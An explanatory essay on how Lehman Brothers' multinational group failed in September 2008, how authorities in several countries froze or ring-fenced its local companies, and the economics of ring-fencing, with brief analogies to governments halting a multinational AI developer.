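# Lehman Brothers' cross-border collapse and what it suggests about halting a multinational AI developer

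## How Lehman Brothers was organised and how it failed

Lehman Brothers was an American investment bank with headquarters in New York and regional headquarters in London and Tokyo. It traded shares and bonds, helped companies and governments raise money, and managed investments for institutions and wealthy individuals. It was the fourth largest investment bank in the United States. The Congressional Research Service's *Lehman Brothers and IndyMac* (2009) reports that it had $639 billion in assets and close to 30,000 employees. On 15 September 2008 its parent company filed for bankruptcy, still the largest such filing in American history. Managers had run the firm as one business, but courts and insolvency officials in at least eleven jurisdictions soon took control of separate parts of it.

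Lehman had borrowed so heavily to buy mortgages and commercial property that a fall of a few per cent in the value of its assets would wipe out its capital. Property values fell, Lehman lost billions of dollars in 2008, and the lenders who funded it from day to day cut their lending.

An AI developer can be organised in a similar way. Its head office may be in one country while much of its compute (the chips and data centres that train and run AI models), some of its money, and copies of its weights are in others. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy and enough compute can run the model. If one state issued a halt order, a binding order that the developer stop training or running specified AI systems, other governments could shut down the parts on their own soil, hold them, or keep them running for their own purposes. Governments faced a version of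 this choice over Lehman, largely because of the group's structure.

### Thousands of companies, one business

Sources disagree on how many companies made up Lehman Brothers. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, through which national supervisors agree on common standards for banks, puts the number at 2,985 legal entities in some 50 countries in its *Report and Recommendations of the Cross-border Bank Resolution Group* (2010). Carmassi and Herring (2015), in *The Cross-Border Challenge in Resolving Global Systemically Important Banks*, give more than 6,000 subsidiaries, but add that fewer than 1,000 of these turned out to have any active relationship to the business. A document from Lehman Brothers itself mentions over 1,200 consolidated subsidiaries, meaning those whose accounts the parent merged with its own. Fleming and Sarkar (2014), in *The Failure Resolution of Lehman Brothers*,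 count 209 registered subsidiaries in twenty-one countries, which is hard to reconcile with their statement that the insolvency laws of more than eighty jurisdictions applied to the foreign companies. For most purposes the useful number is that of active companies, which is under a thousand but still a great many to take through insolvency at once.

Three of them matter most:

| Company | What it was | Main supervisor | What happened in September 2008 |
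|---|---|---|---|
| Lehman Brothers Holdings Inc. (LBHI) | The New York parent | US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), at group level | Filed for bankruptcy on 15 September |
| Lehman Brothers Inc. (LBI) | The US broker-dealer, which traded securities for itself and for customers | SEC | Stayed open for some days, then entered a special US procedure for broker-dealers |
| Lehman Brothers International (Europe) (LBIE) | The London trading firm | UK Financial Services Authority (FSA) | Entered administration on 15 September |

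Lehman's managers organised the work by line of business and paid little attention to the boundaries between companies. A trade that one company made could end up on the books of another, as the Basel Committee noted. A client might deal with a salesman in London and, without thinking much about it, sign a contract with a company somewhere else. While Lehman was operating, this was convenient and helped the group meet tax and regulatory requirements cheaply. In insolvency, it matters which company signed the contract, because that company owes the money. Another Lehman company with plenty of cash has no duty to pay unless it gave a guarantee.

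Lehman was not unusual in this respect. Carmassi and Herring found that the twenty-nine banks international regulators had named as globally important in 2013 had, on average, 1,002 subsidiaries and operations in 44 countries.

A foreign operation can be a subsidiary or a branch. A subsidiary is a separate company under local law. LBIE, for example, was an English company ultimately owned by LBHI. A branch is a local office of the foreign company. LBHI also had a UK branch, and anyone who lent to that branch had lent to LBHI. Two of Lehman's creditors in London could therefore have claims on different companies, in different countries, with different prospects of payment.

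### Where the cash was

*Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner* (2010), by the bankruptcy court's examiner, calls LBHI the group's "central banker". Treasury staff watched the balances of the group's companies through the day. They wired any cash a company did not immediately need to an LBHI account, and sent money from LBHI to companies that ran short. They did this by hand, and because their computer systems were not fully connected, they only ever knew the group's total cash approximately.

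Lehman companies often recorded debts to each other in their books instead of moving money. If a borrower repaid $100 to Lehman Commercial Paper Inc., a subsidiary that held loans, the payment could go straight into an LBHI bank account. LBHI then recorded a $100 debt to the subsidiary, and the subsidiary recorded a $100 claim on LBHI. Many subsidiaries dealt with each other in the same way.

Pooling cash at LBHI let Lehman keep fewer bank accounts, invest idle cash, and fund one company with another's spare cash instead of borrowing. In return for their cash, subsidiaries got claims on LBHI. Hardly anyone had reason to care about the difference while LBHI could pay. Once it filed for bankruptcy, the subsidiaries had to wait with its other creditors to be paid.

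How this worked for LBIE is less clear than the usual account suggests. domain-b's *Lehman UK files $8-billion recovery suit against US parent* (2008), published a week after the collapse, reported that London often sent its cash to New York in the evening, where it earned interest overnight, and got it back the next morning, but that on the last weekend the cash did not come back. Valukas describes a looser arrangement for regulated subsidiaries, which would include LBIE. LBHI funded their obligations in advance, and they paid money back from time to time, but their regulators' rules made them keep more cash in their own accounts than they otherwise would have. The two accounts differ on the timing, but in both, LBIE opened each day counting on money from its parent.

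The amount missing from London is also disputed. Press reports said $8 billion was taken out just before the collapse. LBIE's administrator, Tony Lomas of the accountancy firm PwC, said New York held back $3 billion on the Sunday, according to the Association of Corporate Treasurers (2011). Accountancy Age's *Administrators claim another £2bn for Lehmans creditors* reports that LBIE later claimed $8.9 billion from LBHI, and LBHI claimed $8.8 billion from LBIE. At face value those two claims nearly cancel out, so the $8 billion in the press reports is a poor guide to what the parent owed. But even a good claim against LBHI would not have given LBIE the cash it needed on the Monday morning to pay its staff and settle its trades.

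### Who supervised what

A group's home authority is the authority of the country where it has its head office, and a host authority is that of any other country where it operates. The SEC was Lehman's home authority, and the FSA, which supervised LBIE, was a host authority.

The SEC supervised the group as a whole under its Consolidated Supervised Entities programme, which investment banks joined voluntarily. An incentive to join was that the programme satisfied an EU directive on financial groups, which allowed American investment banks to operate in Europe under SEC supervision. The SEC monitored LBHI, required it to hold capital on a measure based on the international Basel II rules, and looked at its liquidity, meaning its ability to find cash when payments fell due. Each regulated company within the group also answered to its own supervisors. LBI, for example, answered to both the SEC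 as a broker-dealer and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission for its futures business.

In March 2008 another investment bank, Bear Stearns, nearly collapsed. The SEC and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York then began to monitor Lehman on site every day, and the SEC left the New York Fed to design tougher tests of whether Lehman could survive a run, according to a passage of the examiner's report quoted in The Baseline Scenario's *a few words on lehman* (2010). So six months before Lehman failed, the SEC was formally responsible for supervising the group but relied on the New York Fed for a central part of that work.

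The SEC monitored the whole Lehman group, but this was of little use once Lehman failed, because neither the SEC nor any other authority could take over all of the group's significant companies. American law treated them separately: ordinary bankruptcy law applied to LBHI, a special statute to LBI, the bank-failure regime to Lehman's deposit-taking banks, and state law to its insurance companies. American authorities had even less power over the foreign companies.

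### Whose law governs a failed group

When a company becomes insolvent, a court or public authority usually puts an insolvency official in charge. The official gathers what the company owns and pays its creditors in an order set by law. The company's assets and claims make up its estate. In Britain, one such procedure is administration, in which administrators take over from the directors under court supervision. Banks may instead go through resolution, in which a public authority uses special powers to handle the failure, for example by moving deposits to a new bank over a weekend.

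When a failed company has property abroad, there are two competing approaches. Under the universal approach, one country's proceeding governs the whole firm. For example, if a French bank with a branch in Madrid fails, the French authorities wind up the whole bank, including the branch, under a 2001 EU directive. Under the territorial approach, each country handles the local part under its own law. If a French bank with a branch in New York fails, American authorities pay local claims from local assets and send only what is left to France.

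Lawyers call the compromise between them modified universalism. The country where the company has the centre of its main interests runs the main proceeding, other countries may open secondary ones for local operations, and the courts assist each other. A United Nations model law of 1997 follows this pattern, and both the United States and Britain had adopted it before Lehman failed.

A more universal approach could not by itself have kept Lehman in one piece, because all of these approaches deal with a single company and its assets abroad, and Lehman was a group of companies. According to the Basel Committee, a subsidiary goes through its own local proceeding whichever approach a country follows for branches. LBIE was an English company, so English law would have governed its insolvency however generously English courts treated foreign insolvencies. Thomas Huertas, whom Carmassi and Herring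 quote, said that such firms may be global in life but "they are national in death", a phrase regulators have repeated ever since.

In ring-fencing, a host country's authorities keep a foreign group's local assets in the country for local claimants or local purposes. They can do this in a crisis by stopping payments abroad. They can also do it years ahead by requiring a foreign bank's branch to hold a minimum amount of local assets, or by limiting what a subsidiary may lend to its parent.

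### The weekend of 12 to 15 September 2008

Lehman went into its last weekend with almost no plan for bankruptcy. Its managers had avoided making one, partly because they still hoped for a buyer and partly because they believed planning for failure would bring it on. According to Fleming and Sarkar, the managers hired bankruptcy lawyers on Wednesday 10 September and began preparing the petition the next day. As late as Sunday the 14th, they were considering taking six months to unwind the firm's positions.

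On the evening of Friday the 12th, officials called the heads of the large Wall Street firms to the New York Fed to try to arrange a private rescue. One possible buyer, Bank of America, bought Merrill Lynch instead. The other, the British bank Barclays, was willing to go further, but British rules required its shareholders to approve such a purchase, and the FSA refused to waive the requirement. The FSA had good reason to be careful about what a British bank took on. But in refusing, an authority in London with no say over LBHI helped to close off the last way of saving it.

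On the Sunday, Lehman's executives returned from a meeting at the Federal Reserve, and the board resumed its discussion in light of what Valukas records as the Fed's "direct and authoritative statements". LBHI filed for bankruptcy before the markets opened on Monday. Fleming and Sarkar cite an estimate that the abruptness of the filing cost the estate as much as $75 billion, much of it on derivatives contracts that Lehman could have unwound in a calmer process. They also report an opposing view that the estate lost nothing substantial on derivatives, because counterparties initially overstated their claims and the court reduced those claims. The $75 billion figure is probably best read as an upper limit.

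Just before the filing, banks including Citibank and JPMorgan froze LBHI's accounts. LBHI could still receive money but could not pay it out until it regained access on 19 September. The freeze trapped about $259 million that third parties had paid to LBHI for the benefit of Lehman Commercial Paper, though LBHI passed on nearly all of it by the end of the week. The banks were protecting themselves, and no government had yet ordered anything, but the freeze was enough to stop the central treasury and cut off funding to every company that depended on it.

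According to The Independent's *Untangling Lehman's assets*, two PwC partners, Lomas and Steven Pearson, joined LBIE's board meeting in London at lunchtime on the Sunday and worked through the night learning who did what at the firm. A judge made the administration order in a makeshift court at a law firm's offices, and the administrators' appointment took effect at 7.56 on Monday morning.

LBI, the American broker-dealer, did not file for bankruptcy that day. The New York Fed agreed to lend to it, which kept it going long enough for Barclays to buy much of its business within about a week. LBIE had relied on LBHI for its cash, and no central bank replaced that funding. By the time its clients started work that day, LBIE was under the control of administrators who had a duty to its own creditors, and authorities in other countries were starting to freeze the assets they could reach.

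## What each country's authorities froze in the first week

By the evening of Tuesday 16 September 2008, regulators in Japan, Germany, Hong Kong and South Korea had restricted the local Lehman companies and offices, and a judge in London had put LBIE into administration. The regulators used quite different powers. Japan's let Lehman's company there send money abroad as long as enough stayed behind, while Germany's stopped payments altogether. US authorities kept LBI open with central bank loans until Barclays could buy much of its business.

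### The week on London time

London was five hours ahead of New York that week, one hour behind Frankfurt, seven behind Hong Kong and eight behind Tokyo and Seoul.

| London time | Local time | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday 14th, 11 p.m., or Monday 15th, about 12.30 a.m. | New York, Sunday, 6 p.m. or 7.30 p.m. | LBHI told LBIE's directors that it would send no more cash |
| Monday 15th, 7 a.m. | Tokyo, 3 p.m. | Japan's regulator ordered Lehman Brothers Japan to keep assets in the country |
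| Monday 15th, 7.56 a.m. | London, 7.56 a.m. | A judge put LBIE and three other British Lehman companies into administration |
| Monday 15th, morning | Frankfurt, morning | BaFin stopped payments by Lehman Brothers Bankhaus |
| Monday 15th, 1.30 p.m. | Tokyo, 9.30 p.m. | Japan's regulator suspended the business of Lehman Brothers Japan |
| Night of Monday 15th to Tuesday 16th | Tokyo, Tuesday morning | Lehman Brothers Japan filed for insolvency |
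| Tuesday 16th | Hong Kong and Seoul, Tuesday | Regulators restricted four Hong Kong companies and LBIE's Seoul branch |
| Wednesday 17th | New York, Wednesday | Barclays announced its plan to buy Lehman's North American business |
| Friday 19th | Tokyo and New York, Friday | A Japanese court opened the insolvency proceeding; a New York court heard the request to approve the Barclays sale |

The first time, that of the call from New York, is uncertain because PwC gave two. *Witness Statement of Steven Anthony Pearson* (Pearson, 2008) puts the call at 11 p.m., citing the administrators' lawyers. PwC's *Joint Administrators' Proposals for Achieving the Purpose of Administration* (2008), published three weeks later, puts it at about 12.30 a.m. In either case, LBIE's directors had one night to act on the call.

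The Japanese times come from *Press Conference by Toshimitsu Motegi, Minister for Financial Services* (2008), published by Japan's financial regulator, the Financial Services Agency (not to be confused with the British FSA). LBHI filed in the early hours of Monday in New York, and Tokyo's first order followed within about two hours, nearly an hour before LBIE entered administration.

No government had to pass a law first, and some officials had prepared. Monday was a public holiday in Japan, but Motegi said all of the agency's senior officials helped gather information that day. On the Sunday, BaFin, Germany's financial supervisor, had asked the managers of Lehman Brothers Bankhaus whether the bank could survive without its parent, and they said it could not. BaFin had also warned the finance ministry that it would have to stop payments if LBHI filed for bankruptcy. Host authorities that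 already have the legal power and get a weekend's warning can evidently act within hours. A government that first had to find a legal basis, as some might with an AI developer, would presumably be slower.

### Japan: the asset formula and the suspension

The Financial Services Agency's *Administrative Actions on Lehman Brothers Japan Inc* (2008) sets out the 3 p.m. order, issued under Article 56-3 of the Financial Instruments and Exchange Act. The order required Lehman Brothers Japan to keep assets in Japan equal to all its liabilities except those owed abroad. Guarantees counted as liabilities.

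The company had to keep enough assets in Japan to cover everything it owed except its debts to creditors abroad. For example, if it owed ¥100 billion, including ¥40 billion to creditors abroad, it would have had to keep ¥60 billion in Japan. If it had ¥75 billion there, it could send ¥15 billion out of the country. If it had only ¥50 billion there, it could send nothing out and would be ¥10 billion short.

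The agency said it feared that LBHI's announcement would cause money to flow from the Japanese company to its overseas affiliates, harming creditors and investors. The formula went further than this reason required by leaving out every creditor abroad, so an unrelated fund in London with a claim on the Tokyo company got no more protection than LBHI did. But the order only determined where the assets would be held, leaving a later insolvency proceeding to decide which creditors got them.

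A second part of the order, under Article 51 of the same act, required the company to establish exactly who its investors were and what they had deposited, safeguard those deposits, avoid using up its own property unreasonably, treat investors fairly and keep them informed.

The agency also demanded a report on the company's finances. The company replied that, with its parent in bankruptcy, it might be unable to pay its debts in the longer run. That met a condition in Article 52 of the act, and at 9.30 p.m. the agency suspended the company's securities business until 26 September (Financial Services Agency, *Administrative Actions on Lehman Brothers Japan Inc. (2)*, 2008). The company could still carry out or unwind contracts made before 12 September and return assets that customers had deposited.

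The first order alone would have let the company keep trading and taking on new obligations. The second stopped new business but did not expressly stop the company from lending spare cash to an affiliate. When the company filed for civil rehabilitation, a Japanese insolvency procedure, on Tuesday morning, a journalist asked Motegi whether the agency now had to do anything more. He said no, because the agency had already suspended the business in anticipation of the filing.

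### Germany: a payment stop

Lehman Brothers Bankhaus was a Frankfurt bank with branches in London, Milan and Seoul. BaFin (2008) put the bank's balance sheet at about €16.2 billion at the end of 2007, with some €11 billion owed to institutional customers. BaFin was the bank's home authority, although it was a host authority for the Lehman group. Because a branch is part of the company, an order against the bank also covered its offices in the three other countries, at least under German law.

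BaFin used section 46a of the German Banking Act to bar the bank from disposing of assets, making payments, or accepting money other than repayments of debts owed to it. BaFin said it had to secure the remaining assets because the bank was about to become unable to pay its debts.

Members of the German parliament asked the government to justify the moratorium. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Bedeutung des Moratoriums gegenüber der Lehman Brothers Bankhaus Aktiengesellschaft für den Finanzplatz* (2008) reports the government's reply that it was an unavoidable consequence of the filings in New York and London. If the bank later entered insolvency, the moratorium would let all its creditors share equally in what was left. Otherwise, the first creditors to withdraw their money would have emptied the bank. The moratorium also kept customers who had not heard the news from paying in more money.

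None of the bank's regulatory ratios changed between the Sunday and the Monday, according to the same reply. But the bank now expected to lose a large part of what other Lehman companies owed it, and the securities it held as collateral no longer covered the gap. A local company can look sound by its supervisor's measures and still depend on its parent for survival. The government had neither received a request to support the bank nor considered doing so.

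Most of the depositors had good protection. A statutory scheme covered 90 per cent of a deposit up to €20,000, and a private fund run by the German banks covered the rest, up to about €285 million per customer. The government said the private fund protected the roughly €565 million of deposits that health, pension and accident insurers had reported. The German authorities could therefore stop payments knowing that these schemes would repay many local depositors in full. Creditors outside that protection had to wait, including LBIE, whose clients had $1 billion in cash at the bank.

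BaFin's order bound only Lehman's bank in Frankfurt, so it did not stop money leaving Germany for other Lehman companies. *PWC sues Lehman Bros over European funds removal* reports that on the same morning KfW, a German state-owned development bank, paid Lehman €350 million under a currency swap and never received the dollars due in return. The payment went to a Lehman company in New York.

### Hong Kong and Seoul

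Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission restricted four Lehman companies on the Tuesday. The aim was to preserve the companies' assets and protect their clients and the investing public, according to *Lehman Trading Operations Suspended in Hong Kong* (2008), a cable the U.S. Consulate Hong Kong sent that evening. The cable lists the companies as Lehman Brothers Asia, Lehman Brothers Securities Asia, Lehman Brothers Futures Asia and Lehman Brothers Asset Management Asia.

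The Commission did this through restriction notices. Its power to issue them comes from sections 204 and 205 of the Securities and Futures Ordinance. The Securities and Futures Commission's *Notice under Sections 204 and 205 of the Securities and Futures Ordinance* (2018) cites those sections in a later case. A company has 21 days to ask a tribunal to review a notice, and it can also ask the Commission to withdraw or change it.

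The Commission restricted each of the four companies differently. According to the South China Morning Post's *Three Lehman firms suspend HK operations*, Lehman Brothers Asia could no longer deal with clients. The futures company could close out existing trades, but only on the Wednesday. The securities company could deliver securities for cash in the last two days of a contract. The asset manager could carry on its business but could not pay anything out of its own funds. An asset manager mostly looks after other people's money, so closing it would have hurt the clients the Commission wanted to protect.

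*Lehman Brothers Securities Asia Ltd* (HKEX, 2008) records that the stock exchange suspended the securities company from trading shares and options. The exchange's clearing company declared it in default the same day. By Thursday the High Court had appointed provisional liquidators from the accountancy firm KPMG to run the securities and futures companies. *Liquidators for investment bank's HK units appointed* (Kwong, 2008) reports the Commission's view that the appointment resulted from continuous talks with Lehman, so the Hong Kong companies seem to have accepted it.

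South Korea's order affected London more directly, because LBIE's Seoul office was a branch and its assets of about $400 million belonged to LBIE itself, which PwC now controlled. On 16 September the Korean regulator suspended the branch's business and imposed what PwC calls emergency measures. These stopped the administrators from closing the branch's trades or turning its assets into cash. The suspension was to last until 31 December unless the regulator lifted it sooner.

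LBIE ran into milder versions of this elsewhere. By late October the Swiss regulator had frozen $45 million until it knew what the local branch owed and how the administrators would deal with those debts. The French central bank held $67 million of LBIE's money. The administrators got control of it by agreeing to honour the French staff's severance packages, and a French court then recognised the British proceeding. PwC gives no date for either freeze, so both may have come after the first week. But the two cases suggest that an authority holding a branch's assets may release them once it has secured something for local people. This meant delay and some extra cost for LBIE's other creditors.

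### London and New York

In London, LBIE's directors went to court. According to CESR, the committee of European securities regulators, the directors concluded that the firm was no longer a going concern because it relied on daily cash from its parent and that cash had stopped. The FSA took part in the overnight discussions and appeared at the hearing, but a judge made the administration order under the Insolvency Act 1986.

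Administration barred creditors from beginning or continuing legal action against LBIE without permission from the administrators or the court. The administrators could still borrow, sell assets and run what was left of the business, to try to get creditors more than an immediate liquidation would. Pearson told the court that this pause in legal action was essential to bring order to what would otherwise have been chaos.

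Because of Lehman's central treasury, LBIE's administrators at PwC started with no cash and no control over its bank accounts. In the first two days they arranged a $100 million loan from an investment firm, CarVal, mainly to pay September's salaries. Commercial banks might have taken any money deposited with them to cover what LBIE owed them, so the Bank of England opened accounts for LBIE instead, but did not lend to it.

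Without funding, LBIE could not settle its trades. Many of the roughly 50 exchanges, trading platforms and clearing systems that it used cut off its access, and about 140,000 share and bond trades were left unsettled. PwC needed the cooperation of Lehman Brothers Japan to resolve about 45,000 trades in Asia, and the cooperation of LBI to resolve 12,500 in the United States.

LBI avoided this for the crucial few days. Loans from the New York Fed let it keep paying, and the SEC had said publicly on the Sunday night that it would act to protect securities customers. On Monday LBI announced that it would stay in business, according to the Japanese Financial Services Agency's *Press Conference by FSA Commissioner Takafumi Sato* (2008). On Wednesday the New York bankruptcy court received the request to approve the sale to Barclays, and it held the hearing on Friday. The court approved the sale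 over several objections and put what remained of LBI into liquidation under a trustee.

Customers whose accounts moved to Barclays with the business had a solvent broker within days, while the rest had to claim from the trustee. LBIE's customers all had to wait for the administrators to work out who owned what. On 22 September RAB Capital, a hedge fund group, asked the High Court in London for an urgent hearing on the return of its assets, and a judge refused. Other funds told PwC that they might not survive without their money and securities. PwC investigated each case and concluded that it could not yet safely return anything. Ten months after the collapse, virtually all the assets of LBIE's hedge fund and other prime brokerage customers had still not been returned, according to The Hedge Fund Journal's *Wrapping Up Lehman* (2009).

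The Barclays purchase alone does not explain this difference, because LBIE soon had a buyer too. On 23 September PwC announced that the Japanese firm Nomura would buy LBIE's equities business and a sister company's investment banking business, saving some 2,400 jobs. The sale reduced the claims on the estate, but clients' property stayed with the administrators. By then LBIE had stopped trading and thousands of its trading partners were closing out their contracts, whereas the Fed's loans let Barclays buy a business that was still running. Funding determined whether customers faced the insolvency procedure before or after the sale. It was probably not the whole explanation, since LBIE's contracts also gave clients weaker rights over much of what they had handed over.

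The American rescue also caused problems for LBIE. The two firms shared computer systems, many of them run from New York, and even the system that controlled entry to LBIE's London headquarters ran in the United States. PwC sent American lawyers to the Friday hearing to raise concerns about how the Barclays sale would affect LBIE's access to technology and intellectual property, but the court approved the sale. In October PwC was still waiting for LBHI to hand over data about positions held in the United States, and was negotiating with LBHI and Barclays over services that LBIE had previously received routinely.

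### The $8 billion dispute

PwC's largest complaint against New York was about cash that had left LBIE shortly before the collapse. Pearson put it at about $8.2 billion and called the transfers "apparent". Press reports went further and said PwC had gone to court to recover $8 billion so that it could pay creditors, salaries and bills. City AM's *ADMINISTRATORS* says PwC filed in New York. Pearson's statement of 6 October mentions letters to LBHI and LBI but no lawsuit over the transfers. The public version has redactions, so it does not rule out a lawsuit, but the statement is a better guide than the press to how firmly PwC was making its case at that point.

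Lehman's central treasury routinely pooled cash in New York, so a large balance there on the Friday night was not unusual and need not mean that anyone planned to strip the London firm. LBHI broke the routine on Monday by sending nothing back. Some payments that were on their way to LBIE when it entered administration also ended up at LBHI, and part of that money belonged to LBIE's clients.

The transfers could have been routine, and LBIE could still have had a good claim to the money. But once LBHI was bankrupt, its managers could not return $8 billion to one creditor just because it had a sympathetic case. Accountancy Age also reported that LBHI's claims against LBIE were nearly equal to LBIE's claims against LBHI.

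LBIE's administrators eventually recovered £27.8 billion and paid every creditor in full, according to the law firm Mills & Reeve's *Court terminates and extends administrations of various Lehman Brothers companies* (2026). This doesn't settle who was right about the $8 billion, but it suggests that the missing cash was mainly a problem of timing for the creditors as a group. A hedge fund that needed its securities returned in September 2008 could still have failed while it waited.

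### The four tools compared

The authorities could combine these tools, as Japan did, and none of them required the consent of another country.

| Tool | Example in 2008 | What it protects | Harm to the rest of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asset retention | Lehman Brothers Japan | Local creditors, by keeping assets in the country to match their claims | Affiliates can receive only the surplus, and creditors abroad have no matching assets set aside |
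| Payment stop | Lehman Brothers Bankhaus | All creditors of the company, by preventing the quickest from emptying it | Affiliates and their clients cannot withdraw money they keep there |
| Business suspension | Lehman Brothers Japan and LBIE's Seoul branch | Customers and existing creditors, by stopping new business and new losses | Other offices may be unable to finish trades or sell assets, as with the $400 million in Seoul |
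| Emergency funding | LBI | The funded company's customers and trading partners, and the value of its business until a sale | Companies without funding still fail, and may lose access to staff and systems that go to the buyer |

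## Why authorities keep local assets at home

The regulators who held on to Lehman's assets in Tokyo, Frankfurt and Seoul answered to creditors and depositors in their own countries, to the local banks that pay for deposit insurance, and to the taxpayers who might have to fund a rescue. Governments had not agreed how to share Lehman's losses, so any money a regulator let out of the country could end up paying creditors elsewhere.

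Governments have understandable reasons for not making such agreements. Carmassi and Herring point out that before a bank fails, no country wants to make an open-ended commitment to pay for it. After it fails, a host country can always argue that better supervision by the home country would have prevented the losses. Even governments that want to promise cooperation may be unable to deliver it, because creditors can ask a local court to freeze assets, and nobody knows in advance which court will rule.

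### A worked example

Suppose a bank has a parent company in its home country and one subsidiary in a host country. The parent has assets of 60 and owes 80. The subsidiary has assets of 40 and owes 30. Together they have 100 and owe 110, so they cannot pay every creditor in full.

| What happens | Host creditors recover | Home creditors recover |
|---|---|---|
| The authorities pool all the assets | 91% | 91% |
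| The host authority freezes the subsidiary's assets and keeps the surplus | 100% | 75% |
| The host authority freezes the assets, pays local creditors and sends the surplus of 10 home | 100% | 87.5% |
| The host authority waits, and the parent withdraws 20 | 67% | 100% |
| The host authority freezes the assets, which destroys 10 of the parent's assets, and sends the surplus home | 100% | 75% |

Pooling treats all creditors alike, but the host country's creditors lose 9 per cent of their money even though their own company could have paid them in full. A host authority can prevent that loss by freezing the local assets before they are pooled. Once local creditors have received their 30, the authority can send the remaining 10 to the parent, whose creditors then get 70 of the 80 they are owed.

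Waiting is dangerous for the host authority. If the parent withdraws 20 to pay its own debts, the subsidiary has only 20 left to pay debts of 30. Home creditors are then repaid in full, so the home authority has little reason to stop the withdrawal.

The table leaves out any claim the subsidiary would have on the parent for the 20. If the parent's estate paid that claim on the same terms as its other debts, host creditors would eventually recover 100% and home creditors 87.5%, as if the host authority had frozen the assets and returned the surplus. But host creditors would have to wait for a foreign insolvency to finish and would bear the risk of the claim being worth less.

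Now suppose the freeze forces the parent, which was counting on the subsidiary's cash, to sell assets in a hurry and lose 10. The group then has 90 to pay out instead of 100. The parent's creditors recover 75% if the subsidiary's surplus is eventually returned to the parent, or 62.5% if it never is. The host authority still freezes the assets because the subsidiary's creditors recover 100%, compared with 91% if the authorities had pooled the assets and 67% if the host authority had waited too long.

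The authority would still impose the freeze if it destroyed 50 of the parent's assets, because the people the authority answers to would bear none of that loss. But if the freeze cost the subsidiary almost 13 of its own 40, the subsidiary's creditors would do no better than under pooling.

The two authorities could make a bargain that is better than the damaging freeze. If the home authority guaranteed the host's creditors full payment and the host agreed not to freeze assets, the group would keep its 100. Host creditors would get their 30 and home creditors the other 70, which is 87.5% of what they are owed instead of 75%. However, the host authority would have a weekend to decide whether to trust a promise from an authority whose own creditors would gain if the promise were broken.

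### What an authority would give up to keep a group together

If breaking up the group would also hurt the host country, the host authority has a reason to cooperate. Bolton and Oehmke (2019), in *Bank Resolution and the Structure of Global Banks*, worked out how strong that reason has to be. In their model, a bank has a subsidiary in each of two countries. One subsidiary has spare cash, and the other will fail without half of it. The authority in the country with the cash can send the money or keep it. If it keeps the money, its own subsidiary survives but loses the services the two shared, such as computer systems and cash management.

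The authority keeps the money whenever

Δ/2 > (1 − λ)p₂V

Here Δ is the spare cash, and Δ/2 is the transfer the other country needs. V is the value of the local subsidiary's future business, p₂ is the chance of realising that value, and λ is the fraction of it that survives a break-up. If the future business has an expected value of 50 and a break-up would destroy a fifth of it, the authority would lose 10 by keeping the money, so it would agree to send 8 but not 15. A government with part of an AI developer on its soil could similarly weigh what another state asks it to give up against what it would lose if the developer's operations were split.

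Bolton and Oehmke also looked at how authorities decide, before any crisis, whether to plan for a joint rescue. Each will agree only if it expects the benefits to outweigh its likely net payments, so agreement is easier when both countries are about equally likely to pay. The authorities could win over the one more likely to pay by giving its subsidiary more of the benefits. But this increases the largest transfer either might have to make, which makes the plan harder to keep in a crisis. A failed plan can be worse than no plan, because the bank will have relied on money that never arrives, and the result is a disorderly collapse or a taxpayer bailout.

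Countries could try to remove the conflict by sharing one fund. Lóránth, Segura and Zeng (2026) modelled this for deposit insurance in *Common Deposit Insurance, Cross-Border Banks and Welfare*. When a healthy subsidiary lends to a weak one abroad, the insurer in the healthy subsidiary's country faces a larger bill if both fail, while the other country's insurer saves money. A national insurer ignores that saving, so it blocks some lending that an insurer responsible for both countries would allow. The paper traces ring-fencing to this division of financial responsibility, which would exist even if the regulators trusted each other.

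Comparing the euro area with the United States suggests that common deposit insurance may help banks expand across borders. The euro area has had joint supervision of its largest banks since 2014 but no common deposit insurance, and the number of cross-border banking groups has barely grown. The United States, which has had federal deposit insurance since the end of the Great Depression, removed barriers to interstate branches in the 1990s, and the number of banks with offices in more than one state more than doubled in ten years. Other differences between Europe and the United States could explain part of the difference in growth.

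In the model, a common fund also makes a bank less careful when the economy is fairly safe, because the bank can expect one subsidiary to be healthy enough to rescue the other. Lóránth and colleagues find that the extra risk can outweigh the benefit of letting money move between subsidiaries.

### The argument over ring-fencing

Ring-fencing may be rational for one authority and still be bad policy overall. The Basel Committee's working group could not agree on this, and its 2010 report records both views.

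Those who favoured ring-fencing argued that it makes host authorities pay attention. An authority that expects to pay local creditors from local assets has a strong reason to check that those assets exceed local debts, and to act while they still do. It has less reason to check if it expects the home country to handle the failure. The threat of losing foreign assets also pushes the home authority to deal with a weak bank sooner. If the parent fails anyway, a local company with its own capital and cash has a better chance of continuing to serve its customers.

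Some large banks have chosen to have their main foreign subsidiaries raise their own funds locally and hold more capital than local rules require. Carmassi and Herring name BBVA, HSBC and Santander, which consider this a source of strength. A subsidiary cannot easily switch to local funding once a crisis has started, because it needs local lenders who already know it.

Some members of the working group also thought that ring-fencing need not do much damage to the rest of a group. The damage would depend largely on how early the authority acted, whether the parent had planned for a shortage of cash, and how large the local business was. Japan's first order against Lehman was close to this milder kind of ring-fencing, since the local company could still have sent any surplus abroad. The point about early action fits Lehman less well, because Japan and Germany issued their orders only on the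 day LBHI filed for bankruptcy.

Opponents of ring-fencing argued that it can cause the failure it is supposed to protect against. A group may have enough money overall and still fail because the money is in the wrong country. If one authority blocks transfers, the parent runs short of money and becomes more likely to default, which threatens the subsidiary whose assets the authority was protecting. Ring-fencing also leaves the home authority with fewer assets to sell or move into a new bank. Outside a crisis, it can lead international banks to cut back in the countries that restrict them most.

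Carmassi and Herring add that a subsidiary barred from helping its parent may also get less help from its parent when it needs it.

In Brookings' *Understanding ‘ring-fencing’ and how it could make banking riskier*, Wilson Ervin simulated a bank with four equal divisions under a wide range of economic conditions. Widespread ring-fencing made failure about five times as likely as in a bank that could move capital freely, because each division had only its own capital to fall back on. If the collapse of any one division also brought down the others, failure was about fifteen times as likely.

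Ervin was a vice chairman at Credit Suisse, an international bank with an interest in looser rules, though he wrote in a personal capacity. As Bolton and Oehmke note, his analysis keeps the bank's total capital the same in each case. Regulators who ring-fence often demand more local capital, which would reduce the effect. Ervin argued that even half the increase he found would justify a change of policy. His finding that there is an increase seems much more reliable than his estimate of its size.

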